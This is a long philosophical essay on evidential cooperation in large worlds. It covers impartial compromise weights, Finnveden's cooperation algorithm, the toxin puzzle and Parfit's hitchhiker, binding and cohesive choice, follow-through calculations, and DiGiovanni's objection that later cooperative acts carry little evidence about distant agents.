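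Oesterheld argues that everyone should use the same impartial weights. Suppose two agents in symmetrical positions will each sometimes have to choose between taking *x* for itself and giving slightly more than *x* to the other. If both favour their own values even a little, they will both take *x* when the difference is small enough, though both would be better off if both gave. Oesterheld is only moderately confident that favouring one's own values always forgoes gains in this way, and he has no general proof.

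Impartiality is hard to define. Utility functions have no natural scale, so multiplying one agent's utilities by a hundred leaves its preferences unchanged but gives it a hundred times the influence on the sum of everyone's utilities. One could scale each agent's utilities to run from 0 to 1, but an agent that cares mostly about one very rare opportunity would then have little influence on almost any decision, and might do better by staying out of the compromise. Oesterheld prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise. It remains unresolved how to measure that gain and whether an agent with more resources should receive more.

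Barring exact ties, a plan that maximises a weighted sum can't reproduce the cake game's exchange in the table, even though that exchange helps all three players. Whatever the weights, each flavour adds the most to u* when it goes to one particular player, so with two flavours and three players, at least one player gets no cake. Oesterheld suspects that suitable weights exist if each player's expected gain changes smoothly with the weights. In the cake game it jumps, because a small change in the weights can send an entire flavour to a different player. Uncertainty about many future opportunities might smooth out such jumps.

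Even with an agreed u*, agents may not know who should do what. In another of his examples, adapted from Hofstadter, twenty people may each send in their name, and if exactly five do so, each of the five gets a billion dollars. If all twenty make the same definite choice, there will be twenty replies or none. The best they can do from identical positions is for each to reply with probability 1/4, which produces exactly five replies about 20 percent of the time. If their letters are numbered from 1 to 20, they can all follow the policy "reply if your number is 5 or lower", under which five people reply and fifteen do nothing. This succeeds every time, provided that everyone chooses it.

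Oesterheld expects that most values about distant regions require little coordination of this kind, because each region adds to the total independently, as with total happiness. An exception is wanting at least one proof of a certain theorem to exist somewhere, since a second proof adds nothing.

### Rules of thumb

Nobody is going to calculate u*, because nobody can write down even their own utility function. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog (MSR is an older abbreviation for ECL), recommends "cooperation heuristics" instead. A simple one is to help other participants' values considerably when this sets one's own back only slightly, and to avoid harming theirs for a comparatively small gain. Oesterheld has a similar list, and one of his suggestions is to ask before any decision whether participants with other values would plausibly make the same one.

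Potential participants differ in how common their values are, how easy those values are to promote, how much they know about others and how far their civilisation has developed. The CLR post argues that agents with such differences may not always face relevantly similar decisions, and that whether they do depends on how abstractly they understand their problem. They might all look for the rule that would produce the largest gains if everyone followed it, and following that rule could involve quite different actions for different agents. An agent unusually well placed to help a neglected set of values should help it, while others work on projects that many value systems favour.

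For this reason, the post recommends assessing heuristics rather than particular projects. Suppose everyone chooses a project that is good for the compromise overall, without checking whether they could do more good elsewhere. Popular values will then do well and unpopular ones may predictably lose, so agents with unpopular values have no reason to take part. To tell whether a distant agent took the counterpart action, one would therefore need to know how it selected its project, as well as that the project was generally helpful.

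### Following an algorithm as an action

Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, makes the shared choice more abstract still. He counts deciding by a certain algorithm as an action, along with such things as thinking a particular thought. Agents that have no bodily acts in common could still have this action in common. The algorithm he proposes approximates an ideal procedure:

1. Consider all the other agents who are trying to decide what to do, and look for a joint policy that recommends an action to each of them.
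2. Require that one expects to do better by one's own values if one follows the recommendation than if one pursues those values without regard to correlation. This involves estimating how much one's following the algorithm raises the probability that others follow a similar one.
3. Require the same for every other agent, using the correlations that the other agent believes in.
4. Prefer a policy that is easy to agree on. It should share the gains fairly, and no alternative should be better for someone and worse for nobody, by the agents' own estimates. It should also either stand out as a natural choice or still work if other agents' approximations lead them to somewhat different policies.

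In the dollar game with a correlation of 50 percentage points, both players pay under this algorithm, and each expects to gain 50 cents. Finnveden then changes the game so that Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can transfer any sum of *x* dollars to Alice. Alice expects to gain 0.5*x* − 1 dollars and Bob expects to gain 0.5 × 5 − *x*, so both gain if *x* is between $2 and $2.50. At about $2.33, each expects to gain roughly 17 cents, and Finnveden finds this equal split the most natural solution. He also derives a general condition for such a bargain to exist.

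Alice's and Bob's payments are quite different acts, but the argument for using the algorithm involves neither payment. It is only that an agent can do better by using the algorithm than by ignoring correlation. Finnveden infers that one agent's choice to follow the algorithm is plausibly quite analogous to another's, and that the correlations in steps 2 and 3 could therefore be high. This inference is reasonable, but the algorithm can't confirm it, because it takes the correlations as inputs. If they are low, it will not recommend any policy.

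Finnveden lists several flaws himself. The argument is clearest when all the agents know one another's beliefs, and it may fail if each is making wild guesses about what the others guess. A human's rough approximation of the algorithm may not be evidence about what a far more sophisticated agent does, especially if that agent would revise the algorithm on reflection. The algorithm also compares cooperating in one specified way with not cooperating at all, though agents could look for another arrangement that suits them better.

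He illustrates this last flaw with a game for three players, *i*, *j* and *k*. Player *i* can press a button that takes $1 each from *i* and *k* and gives $3 to *j*. Player *j*'s button takes $1 each from *j* and *k* and gives $3 to *i*. Player *k*'s button takes $1 from *k* and gives $1 each to *i* and *j*. The players can also transfer money to one another.

| Who presses | *i* gets | *j* gets | *k* gets |
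|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| *i* and *j* | $2 | $2 | −$2 |
| All three | $3 | $3 | −$3 |

Taken literally, the algorithm should find a deal that leaves all three players above zero. If everyone presses, there is $3 to share, so they could have $1 each. But *i* can reason that if it cooperates with *j* and leaves *k* out, *j* will probably do the same, and they will get $2 each. No transfers can give *i* and *j* at least $2 each while *k* avoids a loss, because that would take $4 and there is only $3. Finnveden thinks *i* and *j* are more likely to exclude *k*, unless the game belongs to a wider setting in which fair treatment matters. *k* might still press its button, hoping that pressing is evidence of a transfer that would leave it at −$1.50 instead of −$2. Finnveden is unsure whether *k* could reasonably believe that.

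This problem is more serious than the others because it remains even if the players are perfectly informed. An agent that has moved to abstract descriptions still has to choose among them, for example between "follow a procedure that benefits everyone" and "follow a procedure that benefits enough of us", and it may be tempted to choose the one that serves it best.

### Can an agent choose the description that suits it?

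Clapping is A's only way of giving, so she claps if and only if she gives. The probability that C gives if A claps must therefore equal the probability that C gives if A gives. Describing her act differently can't change what it is evidence of, so an evidential agent that gets different values for the two descriptions has made a mistake.

How A decides can matter, however. If she claps because she has decided whether to keep or give, her clap is evidence about other agents who decide that question. If she claps to warm her hands, her clap is evidence about agents with cold hands, even if she later calls it generosity. She can't describe the act however she likes, because the description has to fit the reasoning that leads to it. To some extent she can choose how to reason, but that choice is also evidence. If she looks for a way of reasoning that favours her, she should expect C to look for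 one that favours C.

The CLR post calls this mistake "superrationalizing", which means thinking one follows one heuristic when a different one guides one's behaviour. In its example of two value systems, most participants share the practical priorities of Straightforwardists and few share those of Complicatedists. A Straightforwardist may be content to think crudely about the compromise, expecting others to do the same, which would favour popular projects. But it finds crude thinking acceptable because its own values are popular, and Complicatedists don't have that reason. A Complicatedist who takes exceptional care that no rare values suffer makes the corresponding mistake, because its real heuristic is closer to "guard against whatever threatens people like me".

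The post's most instructive case is an unselfish agent, a Complicatedist who puts all its effort into a popular project for the common good. It trusts that agents elsewhere will be diligent enough to notice when they are well placed to help Complicatedism, but it has never checked whether it could help some neglected value system. If even a Complicatedist takes the easy option, there is little reason to expect more diligence from agents who benefit from that option. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* applies similar reasoning to civilisations. A civilisation that makes only a superficial attempt to have its advanced AI systems practise ECL gets evidence that others like it are doing the same.

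### Total and usable correlation

Reasoning about correlation limits which correlations an agent can use. Suppose someone gives to charity out of kindness. The gift may be good evidence that kind people elsewhere give too, and that evidence is part of the giver's total correlation with others. To use it, the giver would have to think about it and let it influence the decision, which would then rest partly on something most kind people have never considered. The usable correlation is what remains when an agent chooses an option because of the correlation.

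The difference can reverse a recommendation. In the simplified version of Hofstadter's game, answering C costs $5 and gives $2 to each of nineteen others. Suppose a participant puts the correlation with each of them at 20 percent. The expected return from answering C is then 19 × $2 × 0.2 = $7.60, more than the $5 cost. But suppose only six of the others think about correlation, and the participant's answer depends entirely on such thinking. The expected return falls to 6 × $2 × 0.2 = $2.40, and D becomes the better answer.

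ECL already allows for part of this problem, since the proposed commitment is to help other agents who do ECL. But a commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* worries that an agent may have been very similar to another until it began to reason about ECL, and that this reasoning may itself break the correlation. To justify cooperating, the agent would need grounds for thinking that the correlation holds even when it takes the correlation into account. The commenter suspects that a full account would resemble acausal trade, with each agent modelling how the other reasons about it. Another person replied that ECL often involves this kind of recursion but doesn't require it, since an agent could in principle do ECL with a rock if the agent's choice made it more probable that the rock would fall.

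The reply is correct that EDT needs only conditional probabilities, but it doesn't provide grounds for those probabilities, since nobody has a reason to think that their generosity is evidence about a rock's fall. When the other party is an agent, similarity can provide a reason, but the agents must be similar in the whole process that produces their decisions, including any thoughts about correlation. Two agents who both reason about ECL from start to finish may be similar in this way.

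People disagree about how similar agents must be for their decisions to correlate. Some think the correlation drops sharply once agents are not exact copies, so that even a difference in mood between two followers of EDT could destroy most of it. Others think that accepting the same decision theory is enough for a substantial correlation, so agents with very different values could be correlated. Oesterheld leans towards the second view. He points out that followers of EDT can hold any values, though he grants that they may also assign conditional probabilities differently.

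Agents who disagree about what would follow from a choice may never get the evidence that would settle it. Suppose that Alice and Bob can read each other's programs but can't work out in advance what the programs will do. Alice considers committing to cooperate, but patterns she has seen in other programs lead her to estimate that Bob would probably respond badly, so she doesn't. Bob, who has learned from different patterns, estimates that he would have cooperated in return. They miss an opportunity, and neither finds out who was mistaken, because Alice never made the commitment. Experience can correct a mistake in arithmetic, but it can't test a prediction about a choice that nobody makes.

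Conversation might not help either. If Alice announces that she will cooperate as soon as Bob says a certain word, Bob still has to estimate, in his own way, what her program would do if he said it. They could occasionally choose at random to collect evidence about the options they normally avoid, but random choices lower their payoffs and can disrupt cooperation that was already working.

None of this makes correlations arbitrary. Agents that predict the same mathematics and the same kinds of program well may well develop similar habits of estimation, and the gains from cooperation give them some incentive to do so. Oesterheld thinks there is probably a correct answer to which decisions correlate, though it may depend on an agent's prior probabilities. But two capable agents could agree on every fact they can check and still disagree about how strongly their decisions are correlated. Distant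 agents are worse off than Alice and Bob because they never observe each other's choices, even when they cooperate. In the dollar game, where the threshold is one third, an agent who puts the correlation at 40 percent pays, and one who puts it at 30 percent keeps its dollar. If both kinds of agent are common, the one who pays has some reason to lower its estimate.

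## Whether deciding to commit settles what the agent later does

A shared decision to commit helps distant agents only if it influences what they do later. Ruth can make her resolution on 1 January, but on 31 July, with $300 in her account and a repair bill to pay, she will be as free to choose as she was in January.

Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, describes decisions as normally binding an agent through authority rather than physical power. If Ruth gives in July because of what she decided in January, she is still in rational control of what she does, and her decision has not set off a mechanism that forces her to act. This authority works well for most plans, because the reasons for making the plan are still reasons for carrying it out. It works less well when the agent benefits from having decided but loses by acting.

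### The toxin and the hitchhiker

The purest case of this kind is in Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). An eccentric billionaire offers a man a vial of toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The man will receive $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether he has this intention. He need not drink the toxin to get the money, and he may change his mind once the money is in his account.

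Say the man would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness, and that if he forms the intention he will drink with probability *f*. Before midnight, EDT values forming the intention at

1,000,000 − 10,000f dollars,

which is at least $990,000. So he should form it if he can. By the next afternoon he knows whether he has the money. Drinking would now be $10,000 worth of bad news whatever his balance is, so EDT tells him not to drink. He can work this out before midnight, and a man who expects to leave the vial alone does not intend to drink from it.

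The son of Kavka's character suggests that he bind himself to drinking, for example by signing a contract that gives all his assets to his least favourite political party if he doesn't drink. The billionaire's contract forbids this, along with hypnosis and hired killers. The man then remembers Newcomb's problem and hopes to find that earlier recipients got the money if and only if they drank. That would matter to an evidential agent who hadn't yet seen his bank balance, since drinking would be evidence that the money was there. But this man will have seen his balance by the time he chooses whether to drink, and he is also the first person to receive the offer.

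Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under voluntary control. If they were commands to oneself, the man would only have to give the command at midnight. Kavka thinks they are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, so those reasons limit them as evidence limits beliefs. The million dollars gives the man a reason to intend to drink, but he has no reason to drink. Kavka allows an exception for people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. Such a person does have a reason to drink in the afternoon, because not drinking would break the promise.

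Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a case like the toxin puzzle, but with a person instead of a machine rewarding the intention. A driver's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and he offers a stranger a large reward to take him home, payable on arrival. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows he would not pay. The stranger can tell, and the driver spends the night in the desert.

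*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gives figures for a version in which the agent will die without a lift, which is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city and detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. If the driver is equally good at recognising honest promises, an agent who would pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent who would not pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Learning in the desert that she is going to pay would therefore be excellent news for the agent. But once she is in the city, news that she is $1,000 poorer is bad, so under EDT she keeps the money.

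Parfit considers the reply that the stranded driver could just decide to keep his promise, since deciding to would be better for him. He answers that nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. To make the decision, the driver must believe that he will sometimes do what is worse for himself, and this belief must be true if the stranger is to trust him. A naive agent could do better, because someone who has never thought about the next day can sincerely intend to drink or to pay. This is little help to ECL, because its participants have thought hard about their decisions, and a naive agent's commitment is evidence mainly about other naive agents.

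A commitment to cooperate with distant agents can have the same structure as these cases. The widely shared commitment brings the good news, but the agent only gives something up when it later acts. In the dollar game, if the correlation is 50 percentage points for the commitment but only 20 for the act, an evidential agent wants to commit but later wants to keep its dollar. The parallel is imperfect because an agent that practises ECL still doesn't know, when it has to act, whether anyone has helped it, whereas the agents in these cases have seen a bank statement or arrived in the city.

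### Binding and willpower

All of these agents would like to bind themselves. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) gives a case in which an evidential agent can want to be bound even if nobody is rewarding its intentions. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten baseball games, and the Yankees have a 90 percent chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. With no other information, the bet on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70 and the bet on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70.

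Before each bet, though, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win. If the agent hears that it will win, EDT recommends betting on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of $1. If it hears that it will lose, EDT still recommends the Red Sox, because a losing bet on them costs $1 instead of $2. So the agent always backs the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 over ten games. If it could bind itself to the Yankees before hearing the predictions, it would do so, and it could expect to gain $7. The agent that backs the Red Sox has the same aims, follows the same theory and has more information than the agent that wanted to bind itself, so its choice doesn't come from weakness of will or short-sightedness.

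The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that cases where only unbound agents do badly don't count against a decision theory, and just show that it is useful to be able to bind oneself. Meacham objects that an agent with the option of binding itself faces a different decision problem, and that doing well in that problem doesn't justify the theory's advice in the original one. He accepts that a theory is not at fault if no theory could do better without binding, but some theories can.

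Meacham also distinguishes two meanings of "binding". In the first, an agent has extra options, each of which leads directly to the result that some plan would have produced. Signing an irrevocable instruction to an employer is close to this. In the second, an agent has extra willpower, so it always carries out whatever it plans. Meacham points out that this willpower makes no difference to agents who follow standard decision theory. They would have carried out any plan that agrees with the theory anyway, and they can't carry out a plan that conflicts with the theory while still following it.

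This is a serious difficulty for the idea that an evidential agent can commit simply by deciding to. If Ruth follows EDT and keeps her money in July because giving it has stopped looking like good news, her problem is that EDT offers her no reason to give it then, not that she lacks resolve.

### Reasons for carrying out a plan

On Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, it is rational to follow through on a plan even if doing so has become worse than abandoning it. A resolute agent drinks the toxin and pays the driver because she planned to, and so she gets the million dollars and the lift. Bermúdez (2010) objects that resolute choice looks compelling from a different perspective than the one from which it could guide action. In the desert, the agent can easily see how good it would be to be resolute. But when she stands at the cash machine and has to decide whether to pay, she has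 already received the benefits of being resolute. McClennen can reply that she should see the promise and the payment as parts of one course of action. She will agree if she already thinks that her plans have authority over her, but whether they do is the question in dispute.

David Gauthier argues that the later self should ask whether carrying out the plan leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. The agent therefore drinks, because being ill with a million dollars is better than being well without it, and pays, because being alive and $1,000 poorer is better than being dead. But if someone makes a threat that fails to deter, carrying it out may leave them worse off than if they had never made it, and then they should not carry it out. In the dollar game with a correlation of 50 percentage points, committing and paying is worth 50 cents more in expectation than never committing,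 so a follower of Gauthier pays.

But the agent in the city can't choose never to have made the plan. Once rescued, she can choose only between paying and not paying. An example of Parfit's counts against the general idea that if it is rational to acquire a motive, it must be rational to act on it. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe, and will probably kill them all if he does. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily mad, so threats no longer work on him, and he reels about begging the robber to go ahead. It was rational to take the drug, and it would be irrational to sober up while the robber is there, but what the man does in the meantime is still mad. Gauthier could reply that his agents use reasoning both to adopt their plans and to carry them out, which a drugged man does not. That is a real difference, but it doesn't show that the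 reasons for adopting a plan are still reasons when the agent has to carry it out.

Michael Bratman's account of intention is more cautious. He thinks that agents with limited time and knowledge do better if their intentions are stable, so they should not reopen a settled question whenever something new appeals to them. For harder cases he adds a No-Regret condition, which is roughly that one should stick to an intention if one would later be glad to have done so and would regret having given up. Suppose a new phone tempts Ruth in July, and she knows that if she buys it, by December she will wish she had given the money away. On Bratman's account she has good reason to keep to her resolution. By the same test, Kavka's character should not drink, because he would be rich and well that evening and would not regret having abstained.

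Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, argues from a counterexample that the No-Regret condition needs revising. He agrees that a person who makes a commitment anticipates looking back on it, but he thinks what matters is whether she can trust herself. Bratman's test has a more basic limitation for ECL, because it protects a commitment only against temptations that pass. If all the good news came with the commitment and none with the act, an agent that lapses and looks back has saved a dollar and lost nothing, so it is in the same position as the man who did not drink the toxin.

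### Cohesive choice

Meacham's own proposal does not rely on plans at all. Let a comprehensive strategy *S* be a policy covering every decision problem the agent could face. In the evidential version, its value is

Σ P₀(w | S) u₀(w),

where the sum runs over the possible worlds *w*, and P₀ and u₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. The agent should always do what the best strategy prescribes. In effect, it does what it would have bound itself to do, whether or not it ever thought about binding itself. A cohesive agent backs the Yankees after hearing the prediction and pays the driver on reaching the city, and it needs no willpower or earlier resolution to do so. In that respect Meacham's rule asks less of the agent than McClennen's, Gauthier's or Bratman's.

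People have objected to Meacham that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current probabilities, not its initial ones. He replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" means whatever standard decision theory recommends. If it means what cohesive decision theory recommends, then a cohesive agent is already doing what is reasonable given its current beliefs, since a strategy can prescribe different acts for different beliefs. That leaves only the question of which theory makes better recommendations, and Meacham thinks that cohesive theories often do. But he acknowledges some odd results. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the evidential form of the theory recommends taking only one box even when the agent can see money in both.

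It is also unclear what the initial probabilities are. Meacham prefers the ones a person ought to have had before she had any evidence, because he finds it arbitrary to use the ones she happened to start life with. Using those probabilities brings cohesive choice close to updatelessness, which raises its own problems about what an agent should ignore.

The defence seems to me good enough to keep cohesive choice a viable rival to EDT, but it does not show that an agent can commit under EDT by deciding to. At the cash machine, an agent following EDT considers what paying indicates given everything it now knows, while a cohesive agent applies a different standard. McClennen and Gauthier also get the agent to pay by changing the standard it applies when it decides whether to pay. Someone could adopt one of these standards and still score plans evidentially, but the case for ECL would then depend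 on more than EDT.

### Commitment as a question of its own

One could also leave decision theory as it is and treat commitment as a separate subject, an idea Elias Schmied explores in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. Many people on LessWrong, an online forum, think that an agent should act as it would have committed itself to act. Schmied suggests that they have been studying a different subject from academic decision theorists. Decision theory would cover which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would cover what we should force our future selves to do, even if it is irrational at the time. He proposes making a single "great commitment", as soon as possible, to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to in advance.

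Schmied thinks that people who have made the great commitment can stand at the cash machine, accept that paying is irrational, and still pay out of loyalty to the person in the desert. He compares this to telling yourself in the evening to get up early, which can get you out of bed even if you don't feel like it in the morning. He presents the idea as a way to make certain recommendations easier to accept, but he doesn't prefer it himself because he thinks it ultimately fails to avoid metaphysics. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on the same proposal, thinks that the rational way of making decisions sometimes leads to an act that isn't rational, much as the best moral rules can require an act that doesn't have the best consequences.

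Schmied tests the great commitment on an extreme case. An agent must take one of two transparent boxes. The right one holds a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up, and the left one holds a real bomb. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put the real bomb there only if it predicted that the agent would take the right box on seeing it. Beforehand, committing to the left box looks best, because it almost certainly means that there will be no bomb and no cleaning. But an agent who made that commitment and sees a bomb anyway must burn to death to keep it. A reader replied that he would give up a few hundred dollars to keep a past self's commitment, but would not burn for it.

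Another reader doubted that making the great commitment is as easy as flipping a switch, and worried about locking in a mistake. Schmied answered that it might be that easy, since it is a kind of moment of understanding. He also saw no need to worry, because if the commitment turned out to require something crazy, you could decide that you had never meant anything like that. This makes the commitment safer but also much less binding, because an agent who may reinterpret it whenever it becomes burdensome keeps most of the freedom it was supposed to take away.

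Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, objected to the separation itself. He thinks the meaning of "rational" matters more than whether people find particular recommendations palatable. He would not concede that we should force our future selves to be irrational unless someone first ruled out a more elegant account, on which we should always do what is rational. Schmied replied that rationality might have two facets, one for choices and one for commitments.

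In a separate exchange, someone asked Wei Dai why he expected his later self to honour a commitment to updateless decision theory when that self would rather not. He answered that he no longer fully endorsed the theory, though he knew of no better one. He said that if his later self did follow something like it, that would be because he thought it was right, according to his best understanding of philosophy at the time, and not because of a commitment.

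Wei Dai then asked why someone who cares only about the real world would want to override a later self who knows more about it. The questioner pointed to the hitchhiker. At the cash machine, the later self knows more and is better off not paying, while the earlier self is better off if the driver predicts payment. The two can want different things without either being confused. I think the questioner is right, and the baseball bets show the same thing. But Wei Dai's first answer matters more for ECL. If a later self cooperates only because it still agrees with the reasoning, then deciding to commit didn't settle what it would do. The commitment gives the agent a forecast of what it will do, and that forecast can be more or less reliable.

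### Committing when one expects to lapse

Agents often have reason to doubt that they will carry out their decisions. In an example from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is invited to write an article but would never write it if he accepted, so they hold that he ought to decline. In a similar example from Meacham, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes there. Under EDT she should stay at home, because EDT takes account of the chance that she won't keep to her plan. Under cohesive choice she should go, because the strategy "go and don't drink" looks best if one assumes that she will follow it. Meacham counts this against cohesive choice, which is his own theory, and surely an agent that is unsure whether it will follow a plan should not assume that it will.

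Whether an agent who expects to lapse should still commit depends on how much harm a lapse would do. If the professor accepts and then doesn't write, he does more harm than if he had declined, because the editor would have asked somebody else. In the dollar game, an agent that commits and then lapses keeps its dollar, as it would have without committing.

A commenter on Schmied's post suggested that one could analyse ECL under EDT by giving each agent some chance of backing out. The following sums do this for the dollar game. They are an illustration, with no source in the literature. Suppose that committing raises the probability that the other player commits by 50 percentage points, and that players who don't commit keep their dollar. Let *f* be the agent's own follow-through and *h* the other player's. Committing adds an expected 3 × 0.5 × h dollars to what the agent receives and costs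 it an expected *f* dollars, so its net worth is

1.5h − f dollars.

If everyone follows through with the same probability, *h* equals *f* and committing is worth 0.5*f* dollars. This is the original game's 50 cents with perfect follow-through, and 5 cents with 10 percent follow-through. Lapses shrink the gain but don't turn it into a loss, because they reduce what the agent pays and what it receives in the same proportion. The gain here is the same whether or not the two players tend to lapse on the same occasions.

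The result changes if some agents are more reliable than others.

| | Other follows through 100% | Other follows through 50% | Other follows through 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent follows through 100% | $0.50 | −$0.25 | −$0.85 |
| Agent follows through 50% | $1.00 | $0.25 | −$0.35 |
| Agent follows through 10% | $1.40 | $0.65 | $0.05 |

An agent that always pays loses 25 cents on average if the others pay only half the time. To break even, it needs them to pay at least two thirds of the time. So an unusually conscientious agent has less reason to commit than an ordinary one, even though they would all make the same commitment.

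The bottom row is not a reason to commit while planning to lapse. An agent with that plan has not made the commitment, and if it reasons its way to an insincere one, it should expect similar agents to do the same, which moves it towards the bottom right of the table. Only agents whose unreliability has a cause that the others don't share, such as a bad memory, get the gains in the left-hand column.

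Lapses can cost more than this when cooperation takes several steps. An agent that starts to found a happy society and abandons it halfway has used up resources and helped nobody. Suppose that each lapse in the dollar game wastes 50 cents in this way. With equal follow-through, committing is now worth

0.5f − 0.5(1 − f) = f − 0.5 dollars,

so an agent that expects to lapse more than half the time is in the professor's position and should decline.

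An agent that rarely follows through may do better with a smaller commitment. In the game without waste, committing to the whole dollar with a follow-through of 20 percent is worth 10 cents. Suppose the players instead commit to a 40-cent version, in which each gives up 40 cents to provide $1.20. If they follow through 90 percent of the time, this commitment is worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 18 cents, assuming it is as strongly correlated as the larger one. Ruth has a similar reason to promise less if she knows that she usually abandons a promise of a tenth of her pay by March.

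### Means short of binding

An agent can also try to improve its follow-through. Parfit lists ordinary ways people change their own motives, such as forming habits, moving house, changing jobs, reading certain books and having children. Such measures avoid the difficulty in the toxin puzzle because they change the later self's preferences, so it doesn't have to act against them.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who is sceptical of the optimistic case for ECL, has considered this approach. He observes that sincerely intending to do something does not make one's future self do it. He also doubts that a later helpful act is much evidence of who made the earlier commitment. He could nudge himself more crudely, for instance by immersing himself in communities whose members have different values, but he has several worries about doing so.

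He is wary of changing his values irreversibly because of a complicated philosophical argument, since he might later change his mind about one of its steps or about his poorly informed guesses at what distant agents value. An ideal agent could adopt new values on the condition that it would return to the old ones if the argument proved confused. Humans can't do this, and someone who has come to love the new values may not want to go back.

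Nudges are also specific to the person. The more concretely DiGiovanni describes what he would do, such as joining a particular community in a particular city, the less reason he has to think that distant agents face the same decision. Finally, he thinks such nudges might fall well short of the commitment that ECL requires.

The means differ in all of these respects, and a rough comparison is possible.

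| Means | Hold on the later self | Ease of undoing | Agents who could do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private resolution | Slight, unless the later self still agrees | Easy | Very many |
| Promise to someone who will mind if it is broken | Moderate | Possible, at a cost | Those with others to promise |
| Joining a community with other values | Gradual and uncertain | Hard once one's values have changed | Few, if described in detail |
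| Direct change to one's own values | Strong | Depends on whether one can build in a way back | Those able to alter themselves |

An unusual method of committing can be worth less than a more common one, even if it makes follow-through more likely, because it can lower the correlation. With equal follow-through *f* and correlation *c*, committing in the dollar game is worth f(3c − 1) dollars. A private resolution with a correlation of 50 percentage points and a follow-through of only 20 percent is worth 10 cents. Suppose that joining a community makes follow-through certain but lowers the correlation to 30 points. The agent then loses 10 cents, and would lose less if the community were less effective at ensuring follow-through.

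An agent could avoid some of this by describing its choice more abstractly, as taking whatever steps it can to keep its commitment. But those steps will work better for some agents than for others. Suppose the correlation is again 50 points, and the agent's community makes it 90 percent reliable, while other agents' measures make them 50 percent reliable on average. The agent then loses 15 cents (1.5 × 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.15). DiGiovanni's worry about weakness therefore applies to other agents' methods as much as to his own.

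A community may also encourage values that differ from the ones the agent committed to. Someone who spends years among animal advocates will probably come to care more about animals, but the agent committed to the combined values of everyone who takes part in ECL. For many of those values, there may be no community on Earth to join.

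## What a later cooperative act tells the agent about others

Suppose Ruth keeps her resolution and sends the $300 on 31 July, although she would rather put it towards the repair bill. If she takes part in ECL as an evidential agent, she wants this gift to be good news about distant agents. Her resolution in January was good news, because agents in many worlds could have been making the same choice. DiGiovanni doubts that the July gift is good news of that kind. His doubt is separate from the worry about follow-through, because it applies even if Ruth pays on time every month.

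### DiGiovanni's objection

DiGiovanni was replying to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, which bases its optimism about unlike agents on a general commitment that they could all make. He thinks that the relevance of ECL depends heavily on this idea. He doesn't dismiss it, and on balance it made him somewhat more favourable to ECL, but he remains unconvinced. His argument has four steps:

1. At some later time, the agent is in a concrete situation where it can do something that is much better for a broad range of values than for its own.
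2. If it does this, others who decide as it does in that concrete situation will probably take the counterpart action.
3. The agent knows that it did not reach its decision by maximising the broad range of values. This knowledge screens off the act from what its earlier self was committed to, and so from what agents in the earlier self's position committed to.
4. The act therefore doesn't secure the benefits of a shared commitment.

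The third step is the difficult one. A stranger who saw Ruth's bank statement might infer that she had devoted herself to the common good in January, and that people like her had probably done the same. Ruth can't infer this, because she knows that she still cares about the same things and gave because an argument persuaded her that giving would be good news. So her gift is evidence about agents who are persuaded by that argument in a position like hers in July, and there may be few of them. DiGiovanni finds the matter philosophically confusing and says he is not confident of his answer.

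The third step does not apply to an agent whose values really have changed, since that agent does maximise the broad range of values. But it also does not need evidence about distant agents, because it now wants to help them anyway. The objection concerns agents who keep their old values and help others only because of what their help indicates about distant agents.

### The tickle defence

Philosophers used the idea behind the third step long before ECL, to defend EDT against a medical example. In this example, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a craving to smoke. Smokers get cancer more often than other people, so not smoking seems to be better news. EDT then appears to tell people to give up a pleasure for no benefit.

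Suppose half the population has the craving. Of those who crave, 80 percent have the gene, compared with 10 percent of those who don't. Whether or not they have the gene, 90 percent of people with the craving smoke, and 10 percent of people without it do. So 73 percent of smokers have the gene (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 17 percent of non-smokers. Someone who knew nothing else would be right to treat lighting a cigarette as bad news.

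But a person deciding whether to smoke can usually feel the craving. Once she has felt it, her probability of having the gene is 80 percent if she smokes and 80 percent if she doesn't. The bad news came with the craving, so she may as well enjoy the cigarette. The craving is the "tickle", which Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, defines as a reliable signal of an underlying state. If S is the state, A the act and T the tickle, then T screens off S from A when

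P(S | A & T) = P(S | T).

An agent might not notice its craving, or the gene might work in some other way. In *The Smoking Lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, an online discussion of a similar case, one participant asks why people can't check whether they enjoy smoking. Another replies that they can in some versions but not in others, and that people don't agree on what the scenario is. If the condition interferes with reasoning itself, some choices may not be open to the agent.

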